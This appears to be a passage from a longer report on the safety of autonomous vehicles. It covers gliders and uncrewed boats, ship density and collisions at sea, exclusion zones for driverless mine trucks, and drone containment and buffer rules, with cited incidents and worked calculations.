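The glider is 200 times heavier than the drone but has a twentieth of its kinetic energy, because it moves much more slowly and kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. A swimmer hit by the glider would feel a nudge. The drone could injure a face or an eye, though regulators treat such light aircraft leniently. The Commission normally requires remote pilots to be at least 16, but sets no minimum age for flying a home-built drone under 250 grams. A lookout or alarm cannot make the ore carrier harmless, so its owner can rely only on the area being empty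 or on the ship avoiding anyone there.

Kinetic energy does not account for several ways a vehicle can hurt people. A turning propeller can cut a swimmer however slowly the vehicle moves, and fuel and batteries can burn when it is stationary. The formula in this form also uses only the vehicle's own speed, but the severity of a collision depends on the relative speed, nearly all of which may come from the other boat.

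### Gliders and fast boats

Drücker, Steglich and colleagues (2015), in *Finite element damage analysis of an underwater glider–ship collision*, simulated a powerboat hitting a glider. Gliders surface every few hours for about 20 minutes to send data by satellite, and a boat can hit them then. The simulated glider was 1.88 metres long and weighed 52 kilograms. The researchers chose a 12-metre fibreglass boat of 7.8 tonnes as a worst case because it was light and fast, with a fragile hull 10.8 millimetres thick. The glider's own kinetic energy is 2 joules, but relative to the boat at its top speed of 19 metres per second, it is about 9,400 joules.

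Drücker and colleagues varied the boat's speed, the angle between the glider and the boat, and the point of impact. At 35 degrees, the glider damaged the hull at speeds above 7.5 metres per second (14.6 knots). At 15 degrees the threshold was 10 metres per second, because the glider tended to slide along the bow before it broke through. At top speed it caused damage at every angle from 0 to 90 degrees, and in one run it left a keyhole-shaped opening in the hull. They concluded that a boat of this vulnerable type would suffer no serious damage below 7 metres per second, and that a large steel ship would suffer none at all.

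The simulations did not include damage to the propeller or the boat's interior, or the flow of water between boat and glider, and there was no full-scale test to check the results against. Even so, they suggest that harmlessness does not depend on the vehicle alone, since a collision with the same glider is safe at 10 knots but may hole the boat at 20.

How often would they meet? Merckelbach (2011), in *Glider*, a set of conference slides, estimated the chance of a ship hitting a glider in the German Bight, a busy part of the North Sea, from the positions that ships broadcast by radio in July 2010. For each square kilometre the glider crosses, his formula is

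*p* = *ρT* × *B*/*L* × *ψ*

Here *ρ* is the density of ships and *T* is the time the glider takes to cross the square, so *ρT* is the chance that the glider shares the square with a ship. *B*/*L* is the width of the ship divided by the width of the square, and *ψ* is the chance that the glider is too near the surface for the ship to pass over it.

The estimated chance of a collision was between about 0.4 and 7 per cent, apparently for one crossing of a 40-kilometre line. A more detailed simulation, in which a fleet of virtual gliders moved among the recorded ships, gave nearly the same figures. The range is wide mainly because of an assumption about how far water flowing around a hull pushes a small object aside. Merckelbach estimates that this effect cuts the effective width of a 20-metre-wide ship to 2.6 metres. Over 20 crossings, which take about a month at 0.3 metres per second, the glider's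 chance of being hit would be between 8 and 76 per cent.

Multiplying these chances by the damage in the simulations would not give the risk to people. Only larger ships and passenger vessels have to broadcast their positions, so Merckelbach's data consist largely of ships that a glider cannot damage and omit many of the small fast boats that it could pierce. He estimated how likely the owner was to lose the glider. German authorities, by contrast, weigh the danger to shipping and other offshore activities before they exempt an operator from the ban on gliders in the country's exclusive economic zone.

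### A stationary craft that injured someone

A real collision closely resembled what Drücker and colleagues had simulated. On 10 August 2024 a 45-foot recreational boat travelling at about 20 knots ran over a SeaTrac SP-48 on Lake Erie, about five nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan. The SP-48, a surfboard-shaped research craft 15.7 feet (4.8 metres) long, belonged to NOAA, the US agency for weather and the oceans, and was holding its position. The boat heeled abruptly and threw its operator to the deck, causing minor injuries, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*. The research craft broke up and fouled one of the boat's propellers.

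The craft was barely moving, so its own kinetic energy was close to zero. The boat was travelling faster than the lower threshold in the simulations, but its hull stayed intact. The sudden heel caused the injury. The researchers had not studied this effect because they measured damage to the hull, not what happens to the people inside.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the boat's operator had little chance of seeing the craft. Only a foot of it stood above the water, in three-foot waves, and its fibreglass hull would probably have reflected little radar energy. The boat's radar and its receiver for other vessels' positions were switched off, as the rules allowed for a boat of its size. CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* describes a similar accident near a wind farm. A vessel carrying workers was heading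 into the sun's reflection when it hit a low-lying uncrewed craft that its crew had not seen. The craft sank at once, and the vessel reached port but needed significant repairs. A small, low craft is less dangerous to hit, but other vessels are more likely to hit it because it is hard to see.

A remote pilot was monitoring the Lake Erie craft from home, with its navigation cameras switched off, while the software kept it within 150 feet of a chosen point. The NTSB judged this passive monitoring insufficient in an area where recreational boats are common, as Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026) reports.

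### Rules that go by length and speed

British rules are less strict for small autonomous craft, mainly in the paperwork they require. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 702 (M) Amendment 2 Maritime autonomous surface ships* (2026) lets autonomous craft under 2.5 metres long operate without the agency's certificate if they meet set conditions. Under the notice it replaced, *MGN 702 Amendment 1 (M) Maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS)* (2025), nobody could be on board such craft, divers could not use them as platforms, and they could not carry dangerous goods or tow anything. The owner also had to keep communications continuously available at a control position and was to see that remote operators had suitable training. The collision regulations still applied, and a person remained responsible for the craft.

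That notice set no speed limit and asked owners only to report the craft's maximum speed. Length alone is a poor measure of energy, since the same craft has eleven times as much kinetic energy at 20 knots as at 6. For craft of 2.5 to 4.5 metres, British Marine's *MCA issues new guidance for small remotely operated uncrewed vessels* reports a limit of six knots, or the speed at which the craft starts to skim over the water if that is lower. Operators must also declare a safety assessment and meet requirements on visibility and remote cameras. Longer craft need a certificate under the workboat code.

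The British industry also has its own guide, the Guide to Best Practice, now in its ninth version. It has no legal status, according to the Society of Maritime Industries' *Maritime Autonomous Systems Regulatory Working Group (MASRWG)*, although several manufacturers say their clients insist on compliance when negotiating contracts.

At 4.8 metres, the Lake Erie craft would have been just too long for either British exemption. In the United States, the NTSB found no industry-wide standards for how visible such craft must be in inland and territorial waters, or how well they must avoid collisions. In October 2026 it recommended that the Coast Guard write such standards. It also advised NOAA to match the monitoring of each craft to its actual level of autonomy, mode of operation and operating area. Under that advice, the same small craft would need close monitoring on a boating route off Monroe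 and perhaps much less where no boats go.

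## Is the open sea empty?

The rule's second step is the claim that nobody is anywhere the vehicle could hurt them. The open sea varies widely, and parts of it are busy. Nobody has a complete count of the people on it, so the ocean's size alone doesn't make the claim safe for a ship in mid-ocean.

### Where the open sea begins

The law of the sea divides the water into zones by distance from the coast, and "open sea" is not one of them. A country's territorial sea extends at most 12 nautical miles from its baseline, which is usually the low-water mark. Its exclusive economic zone, where it controls fishing and drilling, can extend to 200 nautical miles. The high seas begin beyond that and belong to no country.

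In European accident statistics, the high sea begins 12 miles out, while in law it can begin as far as 200 miles out. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) runs a database of accidents reported by the EU countries, Iceland and Norway. EMSA's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025* (2025) counts everything beyond the territorial sea as "high sea", a label that replaced "open sea" in the database in 2023. Neither boundary depends on how many people are there, and an owner who used the statistical one could leave a ship's bridge unattended across most of the North Sea.

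### Who is out there

Merchant ships cross every ocean at all hours, typically with about 20 people aboard. Fishing crews also work far from land. In EMSA's records for 2015 to 2024, fishing vessels are the only type of ship with more accidents on the high sea than in any other area. They made up 17 per cent of the ships in reported accidents but 60 per cent of the 187 ships lost.

Yachts cross oceans with one or two people aboard. A lone sailor has to sleep, and if the bridge of an approaching ship is empty, nobody is keeping watch on either vessel. Migrants sail from West Africa to the Canary Islands in open wooden boats, often with dozens of people aboard, and boats whose engines fail can drift for weeks.

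Other people at sea are in danger because of an earlier accident. Ships sent 741 distress calls over Inmarsat's satellites in 2025, about two a day, according to PortNews' *Tankers top ship distress calls for eighth year*. Not every call means a crew has taken to the lifeboats, but EMSA counts 263 abandoned ships in ten years. Breakdowns are far more common. MarineLink's *By the Numbers* (2026) reports the insurer Allianz's count of 1,505 machinery failures on vessels over 100 gross tons worldwide in 2025. A ship that loses its engine drifts with its crew still on board.

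### Counting ships by radio and by satellite

Most figures for traffic at sea come from the automatic identification system (AIS). A ship's AIS transmitter broadcasts its identity, position, course and speed by radio every few seconds while it is under way. Nearby ships and shore stations receive the signal, and satellites receive it farther out. To map traffic, analysts divide the sea into squares and calculate the average number of ships in each over a month or a year. The result is a density, such as one ship per 1,000 square nautical miles.

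Such a map averages past traffic, so it can go out of date. PortNews reports that disruption has pushed some container ships onto the longer route around the Cape of Good Hope, so an older map would understate the traffic there.

The map also omits every vessel that does not broadcast, including many of the small boats that were missing from Merckelbach's data. Crews can switch off the transmitter or falsify its signal, and signals get lost in the clutter near coasts, according to The Maritime Executive.

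Global Fishing Watch, which monitors human activity at sea, led a study of this gap, published in *Nature* in January 2024. The researchers used satellite radar images, which show ships at night and through cloud, and ordinary satellite photographs. The images dated from 2017 to 2021 and covered about 15 per cent of the ocean's surface, where more than 75 per cent of industrial activity takes place. Software sorted the objects in them into fishing vessels, other vessels and fixed structures, with more than 90 per cent accuracy for every class. The researchers then compared the vessels with 53 billion AIS positions to find those that matched no broadcast.

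About 75 per cent of industrial fishing vessels, many of them around Africa and south Asia, were missing from public AIS tracking, as were more than 25 per cent of transport and energy vessels, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Study reveals 75 percent of the world’s industrial fishing vessels are hidden*. A count based on AIS alone would therefore need to be multiplied by about four for industrial fishing vessels and increased by at least a third for transport and energy vessels.

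A satellite can miss a broadcast that a ship 10 miles away receives clearly, so an autonomous ship would pick up broadcasts from more vessels than these percentages suggest. But the radar images do not show objects smaller than about 15 metres, according to Earth.com's *Earth's oceans are filled with what scientists are calling "dark vessels"*. Many yachts, migrants' boats and small fishing boats are therefore missing from both counts. The images also leave out 85 per cent of the ocean, including most of the water that a ship crosses on a long passage.

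Global Fishing Watch's *Satellite radar imagery and machine learning provide new method to fill gaps* describes a comparison of radar and AIS for pelagic longliners, which fish further out, in open water, with long lines of baited hooks. The vessels that did not broadcast were in roughly the same places as those that did, and the researchers found no large hidden fleets. The global study, by contrast, found dense traffic in large areas where public tracking had shown almost none. For longliners, at least, an AIS map seems to be a fair guide to where the vessels are, but it understates their number.

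### From density to encounters

The global study allows a crude estimate of how many ships there are in a given area of ocean. On average about 63,000 ships were afloat at any one time, according to a news report reposted by ICSF, an organisation that supports fishworkers. If all of them were in the mapped waters, there was one ship per 250 square nautical miles there. If they were also three-quarters of all ships, about 21,000 more were spread over the rest of the ocean, or roughly one per 4,000 square nautical miles. This estimate treats a share of industrial activity as a share of ships, and it ignores small boats.

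One condition Lehtovaara and Tervo's white paper sets for the officer to leave the bridge is that no other vessel is within 10 miles. A circle of that radius covers 314 square miles. If ships were scattered at random at these densities, the circle would be empty about 93 per cent of the time in the unmapped ocean and 29 per cent of the time in the mapped waters. In practice ships bunch along routes, so the circle would be empty less often around a ship on a popular route.

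A clear circle at one moment is much easier to find than a clear path for a whole passage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one small, stationary boat per 1,000 square nautical miles, and that a ship sails 4,000 miles without changing course to avoid any of them. It will hit every boat within a strip 0.05 miles (93 metres) wide, which is about right for an ore carrier 62 metres wide and a boat of up to 31 metres lying across its path.

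Area swept = 4,000 × 0.05 = 200 square miles

Expected collision courses = 200 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2

On average, then, the ship is on a collision course with a boat once every five passages. The number of such encounters grows in proportion to the distance sailed.

| Distance sailed | Area swept | Expected collision courses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 hours at 15 knots (120 miles) | 6 square miles | 0.006 |
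| One passage (4,000 miles) | 200 square miles | 0.2 |
| Ten ships making ten passages each (400,000 miles) | 20,000 square miles | 20 |

An owner can reasonably expect to meet nobody during tonight's watch, but with ten ships should expect 20 collision courses over the hundred passages. The chance of a collision course on a single passage would fall to one in 1,000 only if there were just one boat per 200,000 square miles, a square almost 450 miles on each side.

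The expected number for one passage is higher if the boats are moving, because a boat that crosses the ship's path at right angles can collide with it anywhere along the ship's 340-metre length. If the boats travel at a third of the ship's speed, the strip widens by about 115 metres and the expected number rises from 0.2 to about 0.45.

A ship on a collision course with a boat may not hit it, since the boat's crew may see the ship and move, or the ship's software may steer around the boat. The number of deaths depends on how often both fail. But the plain rule requires that nobody be there to hit. About 18 per cent of passages would not meet this requirement in an ocean with one stationary boat per 1,000 square miles, which most people would call empty.

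### Accidents by sea area

EMSA's 2025 overview covers 26,751 accidents and near-accidents between 2015 and 2024. Of these, 51.7 per cent happened in internal waters, including ports, 23.2 per cent in the territorial sea and 21.4 per cent, or about 5,700, on the high sea. Many of the high-sea cases happened within 200 miles of a coast. In 2020 and 2022, more accidents happened between the territorial sea and the 200-mile limit than in the territorial sea. EMSA published a newer edition, the *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2026*, in October 2026.

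The 2025 overview does not show how many of the accidents on the high sea were collisions, or how many people died in them. Across all waters, collisions caused about 170 deaths in ten years. That is 33.8 per cent of deaths from accidents to ships, more than any other type of accident caused, although EMSA counts some accidents under more than one type. EMSA's *Safety Analysis of EMCIP Data* (2022) breaks down collisions, groundings and contacts with objects by sea area, but it excludes accidents that involve only fishing vessels, the type of ship most often in trouble far from land.

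Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, counted 22 deaths in 2025 in accidents involving EU-registered ships, 10 of them in the Atlantic and two in the North Sea, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-registered ships saw 22 fatalities in 2025, deaths rise globally*. The Atlantic figure does not separate deaths in mid-ocean from those near the coast.

Totals also depend on what the statisticians include. Using the same database, EMSA reports 37 deaths for 2024 and Eurostat reports 15, partly because Eurostat's figure covers only EU-registered ships that were moving. Both leave out most accidents to fishing vessels under 15 metres.

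These totals are counts, not rates. Il Nautilus' *Eurostat* (2026), an article in an Italian shipping newspaper, repeats a warning from Eurostat's analysts that the number of deaths is not a death rate relative to traffic. The same applies to Allianz's count of 2,818 incidents worldwide in 2025 and to the 67 collisions that the Nautilus Federation, a group of seafarers' unions, reports from British data for that year. Calculating a rate requires dividing by the time ships spent in each area or the distance they sailed there.

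The same share of accidents can make the high sea safer or more dangerous than other waters, depending on how much time ships spend there. Suppose that ships spend 70 per cent of their time on the high sea. With 21.4 per cent of the accidents there, an hour on the high sea is about nine times safer than an hour elsewhere. If ships spend only 10 per cent of their time there, an hour on the high sea is nearly two and a half times more dangerous. Both time percentages are invented. EMSA does calculate one rate, an average of 131 accidents and near-accidents a year per 1,000 EU-registered ships, but it divides by the size of the fleet, so a ship that spends the year in port counts as much as one that is always at sea.

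Even a proper rate for the open ocean would describe ships with an officer on watch. When an officer sees a boat ahead and steers around it, nothing enters the database. Few collisions far from land could mean that there are few boats, or that officers steer around nearly all of them. An owner who wants to take the officer off the bridge needs to know which is true, and can't learn it from accident statistics.

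### The Solong: a ship with no effective look-out

On the morning of 10 March 2025 the container ship Solong ran into the tanker Stena Immaculate, which was anchored in the North Sea near the mouth of the Humber. The Solong was 130 metres long and had left Scotland for Rotterdam the evening before with 14 crew. The tanker was 183 metres long and carried 23 crew and more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel, according to The Independent's *Ship captain jailed over fatal crash off Yorkshire coast*. Leaking fuel caught fire and the blaze engulfed both ships. Mark Angelo Pernia, who was working on the Solong's bow, died. Rescuers picked up everyone else.

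Baird Maritime's *UK accident investigators publish interim report on deadly ship collision* puts the collision 14 nautical miles from Spurn Head, the nearest headland. The Independent puts it about 12 miles off the coast. The site was therefore very close to the line where EMSA's high sea begins, but it was not empty. Eight other vessels were anchored in the same area, Crisp (2025) reports in *No dedicated lookouts on collision vessels*, citing the interim findings of Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB).

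The Solong's master, Vladimir Motin, had taken over the watch at 7 a.m. and was alone on the bridge. Visibility ranged from a quarter of a mile to 2 miles, and the ship was travelling at about 16 knots when it hit the tanker at 9.47, according to gCaptain's account of the same findings. Neither ship had a dedicated look-out. The tanker's operator, Crowley, replied that watch rules are different for a ship at anchor, according to Ship Technology.

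The tanker had been visible on the Solong's radar for 36 minutes, so at that speed the two ships were more than 9 miles apart when it first appeared. Motin told the court that he tried to turn when they were a mile apart, about four minutes before the collision, but pressed the wrong button and failed to disengage the autopilot. He did not slow down, attempt an emergency stop or sound an alarm. He had also switched off the system that requires someone on the bridge to press a button every 30 minutes to show they are awake, according to The Maritime Executive's *Captain of Solong Gets Six Years as Court Cites “Complacency and Arrogance”* (2026). Motin denied that he had been asleep or had left the bridge. A jury found him guilty of manslaughter by gross negligence, and on 5 February 2026 the judge, who called his account "extremely implausible", sentenced him to six years in prison.

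For about half an hour, the Solong could effectively hold a course but not avoid anything, and nobody was correcting it. Its equipment had detected the tanker in ample time, but the radar was not linked to software that could steer clear or to an alarm that would bring a person. Under the B ZERO limits, an alarm would have called an officer 12 minutes before the impact, when the Solong was still about 3 miles away.

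The case can therefore support preferring an empty bridge with good alarms to an occupied bridge without them. But the Solong had an alarm meant to catch an inattentive officer, and the master turned it off. A crew annoyed by the alarms on an automated bridge could do the same, and the calculation by Yildiz and colleagues, in which both the system and the officer have to fail, would no longer hold.

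Collisions and groundings of merchant ships showed no sign of becoming rarer in 2024, and the MAIB wrote of a need to "radically rethink the role of human watchkeepers", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It is therefore fairer to compare an autonomous ship with the watches that crews actually keep, including some as poor as the Solong's, than with a perfect look-out, which would be too high a standard.

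### A fishing boat far from land

A collision in the South China Sea shows that people can be killed even where there are far fewer ships. Before dawn on 2 October 2023, a tanker hit the Philippine fishing boat Dearyn about 85 nautical miles north-west of Scarborough Shoal, well over 100 miles from the nearest large island. The Philippine Coast Guard reported that the boat was moored at the time. Three of the 14 people aboard died, including the captain. The Coast Guard used ship-tracking data to identify the tanker as the Pacific Anna, registered in the Marshall Islands.

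| | Solong and Stena Immaculate | Pacific Anna and Dearyn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place | Anchorage off a busy estuary | Open water, more than 100 miles from a large island |
| Vessel that was hit | Tanker at anchor, 23 crew | Moored fishing boat, 14 people |
| Deaths | One, on the ship that was moving | Three, on the boat that was hit |
| How survivors got away | Local boats and emergency responders picked them up | They headed for land in the small boats they fished from |

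Both vessels that were hit were stationary, so in each case only the moving ship could realistically have prevented the collision. The Solong was in crowded water, and a rule that allows an empty bridge only where nobody is near would have required an officer on its bridge. The Dearyn was somewhere an owner might suppose nobody was near.

The two also differ in who bears the harm. The Solong's crew had a strong reason to want a good watch, because a collision with a large tanker could kill them too. A big ship that runs over a small wooden boat may suffer little more than scratched paint, and the people on the ship may not notice the impact, especially if most of them are asleep and nobody is on the bridge. The ship would then sail on without calling for help, and the survivors would depend on whatever boats and radios they had left.

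## Keeping people out and the vehicle in

Maps of past traffic can make busy water look empty, and population maps can do the same for land. Drone operators often use census data, which records where people live, to estimate how many people are below a flight. EASA warns in its *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) that census maps typically show commercial, industrial and recreational areas as unpopulated, even though they can be crowded at certain times of day. A national authority may therefore assign such places a high population and then let the operator show that few people are there during a particular flight.

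A mining company can go further because it controls the roads. It can mark off an area, decide who enters, and have its machines stop when somebody gets in the way. The claim that nobody is in danger then depends on barriers that the company maintains and can inspect. The company also has to keep the vehicle inside the area, because a vehicle that leaves could endanger people outside.

### How mines separate people from driverless trucks

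Mines have used driverless haul trucks commercially since 2008. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a report for the American occupational health institute NIOSH, gives a worldwide total of 1,070 for 2022, including 706 in Australia. The manufacturer Komatsu alone has since put its 1,000th into service, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Mining giant Komatsu reaches 1,000th autonomous haul truck*. At 40 km/h, just the 290-tonne load of that truck has a kinetic energy of about 18 million joules, roughly the energy released by 4 kilograms of TNT, so no mine can rely on such a vehicle being harmless.

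The international safety standard for these machines is ISO 17757. Its second edition (ISO, 2019) was confirmed as current in 2024. *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant*, a guideline from the New South Wales mining regulator (NSW Resources Regulator, 2020), quotes the standard's definitions. An autonomous operating zone is a designated area where machines may work in autonomous mode. In that mode a machine performs all its safety-critical functions without interacting with an operator. A person may still give it a destination but doesn't need to take control.

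The standard leaves setting up the zone to the mine. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice that courts in the state can use as evidence, recommends fixed entry and exit points, perimeter protection, signs and, if possible, separate roads for crewed light vehicles. It also recommends that the system shut down to a safe condition when part of it fails, and that the mine be able to isolate all or part of the zone in an emergency.

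Underground mines can keep people out of the zone almost entirely. Mines that use semi-autonomous loaders, which collect broken rock and carry it to a dumping point, currently keep all other equipment and pedestrians out. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries involving these loaders, and they think the isolation is part of the reason. The isolation has still failed in zones with several working faces, where people have started a machine at one face while other people were at another.

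Open-pit mines, by contrast, cannot keep everyone out. The NSW Resources Regulator stresses that people will still be in the zone to inspect it, repair machines, maintain the roads and drive service vehicles. The mine therefore tracks them. Crewed vehicles carry a device that reports their position to the control system and shows the driver each truck's assigned path, known as its permission line. A vehicle without the device needs an escort that has one.

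The control system projects a "safety bubble" around each tracked vehicle. If a crewed vehicle enters a truck's path, the truck brakes. Trucks also have their own obstacle sensors, and they stop when they lose communication. So the zone is not strictly empty, since tracked vehicles may be inside it, but a truck should never be moving towards one.

### What went wrong in 61 incidents

Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched the Western Australian regulator's database for January 2010 to May 2021 and found 61 incidents with automated equipment, 53 involving haul trucks and 8 involving drill rigs. Mines do not have to report every minor event, so the real number is higher.

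| What happened in the haul truck incidents | Number |
| --- | --- |
| A crewed vehicle entered the path of a driverless truck | 18 |
| A truck lost its grip, usually on a wet road | 10 |
| A mechanical or electrical part failed | 10 |
| A person was driving the truck at the time | 3 |
| Other | 12 |

Seven of the 18 encounters with crewed vehicles ended in collisions. One happened in 2014 at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the control room operator directed a truck to turn right and loop round towards an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but the mine had not signposted it or marked it on the ground. The driver of a water cart coming the other way did not know the truck was about to turn. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time.

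In 2018, somebody entered the wrong boundary for an autonomous drill rig, which then crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working. They saw it coming and called the control room, where an operator, the last barrier, stopped the drill about 15 metres from a crewed one. As in the previous case, the zone in the software differed from the zone on the ground.

A driver's trust in the trucks can also weaken the barriers. In January 2018 a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than 10 metres in front of a truck that had braked for it, and the driver neither stopped nor reported the event. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver expected the truck to stop. They add that the same event on a wet road, where trucks have slid out of their lanes, could plausibly kill someone.

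The most revealing case involved people on foot. In December 2019, a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two trucks stopped. According to *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) from DMIRS, the department that had taken over mine safety in the state, staff believed the trucks had lost communication and sent two operators to drive them away manually. But the trucks were still connected. They had stopped because nearby crewed vehicles had lost their connection, and the safety bubbles around those vehicles were holding the trucks in place.

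Staff then switched off the crewed vehicles. When they switched off the last one, its bubble disappeared, and the trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other stepped aside as the second truck drove past.

Nothing in the system had malfunctioned at that moment. It kept trucks away from vehicles with devices, but the trucks' own sensors did not detect a person about to climb aboard. After a communications failure and system reset exposed a mineworker to serious harm, Mining Monthly quoted Hill, a union official, who wanted a stricter rule that no vehicle should operate while a mine worker is on the ground in the area. For people on foot, at least, this is the same as requiring the area to be empty.

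At Wilpinjong, a coal mine in New South Wales, the only barrier was a procedure. Crewed machines were supposed to stay out of any strip where a semi-autonomous dozer was working, and no collision avoidance system was running. In May 2019 an excavator entered one of these strips. A trainee under instruction was supervising three dozers from a remote station and busy with a fault on another machine. The dozer working there reversed into the excavator, pushed it 1.5 metres into the rock face, and kept hitting it while driving towards its programmed position. The dozer stopped after about 14 seconds. The excavator's operator was unhurt.

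The supervisor at Wilpinjong had camera views of the dozer but was looking at a different one, so supervision was a poor substitute for a barrier that stops the machine. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) lists separation and collision avoidance among the critical controls for such equipment, along with mine layout, suitable autonomous systems, and secure isolation of machines from their energy sources.

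### Are mines safer with these zones?

Company figures suggest a large drop in incidents with autonomous trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that the mining company Rio Tinto recorded 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its others. BHP reports 75 per cent fewer collision incidents at Jimblebar than at its mines without autonomous trucks. At Jimblebar, the rate of all truck incidents, including minor ones, fell from 590 to 51 per million hours over four years that included the change to driverless trucks.

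Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, found a much smaller difference. They analysed 998 incidents at a Western Australian mine and, for the same financial years as the Jimblebar figures, calculated an average of 968 per million hours for crewed trucks and 866 for driverless ones. The most common hazard was the state of the road for driverless trucks and the driver's awareness for crewed trucks. They concluded that automation had changed the risks but not eliminated them.

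The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. A fall over time may be partly due to other changes at the mine, and because Rio Tinto's autonomous sites are mostly in Australia, they may differ from its other sites in more than their trucks. The evidence on collisions still favours the driverless mines fairly strongly. Their record supports the claim that the zones make mines safer, but not that nobody in a zone can be hurt. The department in Western Australia asks only for safety equivalent to or better than a conventional operation could offer.

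### Controlled ground below a drone

Drone operators can use a simpler version of the mine's zone called a controlled ground area, where only involved persons may be present. Enforcing this might require closing a footpath, posting someone at each entrance and landing the drone if anyone else gets in.

An operator who relies on control of the ground has to control more than the area directly under the route. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) bases ground risk on everything below the permitted flight plus a buffer around it, so the operator has to control the buffer too.

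EASA's safety target for drone flights leaves out involved persons, but the collisions in the mines show that informing and instructing people doesn't always keep them safe. The drivers of the crewed vehicles were mine workers, and many would probably count as involved under the drone rules. They had a display in the cab and instructions to follow, but seven of them still collided with driverless trucks.

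### Farm fields

California did not accept as a general rule that farm fields are empty, though farmers also work on private land and could claim this. When the state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board rejected a petition on driverless tractors in 2022, its regulations required an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm equipment whenever it moved under its own power, whether or not anyone else was in the field. Workers pick, prune and irrigate in fields that are empty for most of the year, so a regulator has some reason not to treat a field as empty by default.

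Grain Producers Australia (2021) worked with manufacturers to develop a code of practice for autonomous farm machinery, drawing on the Western Australian mining code. The international standard for such machines (ISO, 2024) sets out design principles to prevent them from unintentionally leaving their autonomous operating zone. It does not cover the zone itself, so someone still has to decide where the zone lies and who may enter it.

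### Where a drone may go, and where it may end up

Containment means measures that stop a vehicle from leaving its approved area. The most precise rules for it are in the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for assessing drone flights that aviation authorities developed together. EASA adopted version 2.5 in September 2025. An operator who uses SORA must draw four areas.

| Area | What it is | What it means if the drone is there |
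| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight geography | The space for normal flight | Normally, all is well |
| Contingency volume | A margin around the flight geography | Something is wrong, and the crew must bring the drone back or land it safely |
| Ground risk buffer | Ground surrounding the area below the contingency volume | Control is lost, and the flight should end here |
| Adjacent ground area | Ground beyond the buffer | The drone has flown away and may crash |

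The flight geography and the contingency volume together make up the operational volume, the space in which the operator intends to fly safely. If the drone reaches the outer limit of this volume, the crew should start emergency procedures, which may include ending the flight deliberately. EASA describes loss of control as, among other things, a situation "whose outcome highly relies on providence".

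In the method's eighth step, the operator works out how reliable the containment has to be. The required robustness is low, medium or high, depending on the drone's characteristics, how many people live or gather nearby, including any outdoor crowd within a kilometre of the operational volume, and how strict the flight's other safety requirements are. SORA's risk classes determine those other requirements. For a drone under 250 grams, EASA always treats the containment requirement as low.

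At the low level, the operator declares that the containment is good enough. At the medium level, the operator normally has to provide evidence, and at the high level the authority or a body it designates has to verify it. High-level containment also requires a design verification report from EASA. A drone flying over an empty moor beside a town may need better containment than the same drone over a moor with nothing around it, because it could endanger people in the town if it left the moor.

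EASA also tells operators not to add space they do not intend to use just to change which ground counts as adjacent. Otherwise an operator could draw a larger volume on paper so that the calculation included less of the town.

SORA also allows for drones so automated that no pilot can intervene. Nobody could then start the emergency procedures, so the drone would have to detect the boundary and end the flight by itself. Containment therefore matters more on these flights, even over empty ground.

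### How wide a buffer must be

A boat's buffer can be estimated from how far it travels after a fault. Let *v* be its speed, *t* the time that passes before something starts to stop it, and *d* the distance it needs to stop. The buffer must be at least

*B* = *vt* + *d*

In an invented example, a boat travels at 10 metres per second (about 19 knots), needs 30 seconds to detect a fault, and needs 200 metres to stop. It covers 10 × 30 = 300 metres before it begins to slow down, so the buffer must be at least 500 metres wide, and the reaction time accounts for 300 of those metres. The response times below are for a boat that cannot stop itself and has to alert a person. Rødseth and Wennersberg used them for an operator ashore and a sleeping crew.

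| What stops the boat | Time before it starts to slow | Distance covered in that time | Buffer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An automatic cut-off | 30 seconds | 300 m | 500 m |
| A remote operator who needs 1 minute | 90 seconds | 900 m | 1,100 m |
| A crew member who needs 20 minutes | 20.5 minutes | 12,300 m | 12,500 m |

For this task, an automatic cut-off is far better than a person on call. The buffer also depends on speed. At 20 metres per second, the boat covers 600 metres before it starts to slow. If it brakes equally hard, its stopping distance rises fourfold to 800 metres, so the buffer becomes 1,400 metres.

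The formula assumes that the boat stops. If the fault is in the system that controls the engine, the cut-off may fail with it, and a boat with ten hours of fuel could travel 360 kilometres. The cut-off therefore has to work independently of that system. Even a boat with its engine off may still move, as the towing accident in Channel Islands Harbor showed.

The buffer also has to be empty of people. If people are fishing in a 500-metre strip of water at the edge of the area, a vehicle that strays into it could still endanger them.

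Drift adds to the buffer. If a current of half a metre per second (about 1 knot) carries the stopped boat for six hours before anyone recovers it, the boat moves another 10.8 kilometres, and the buffer grows from 500 metres to 11.3 kilometres.

### Falling, stopping and drifting

A drone that loses power comes down within minutes, and usually much sooner. The operator's main concern is where it lands, so ending a flight over empty ground can be the safest choice. Once down, the drone can still start a fire but can no longer hit anyone.

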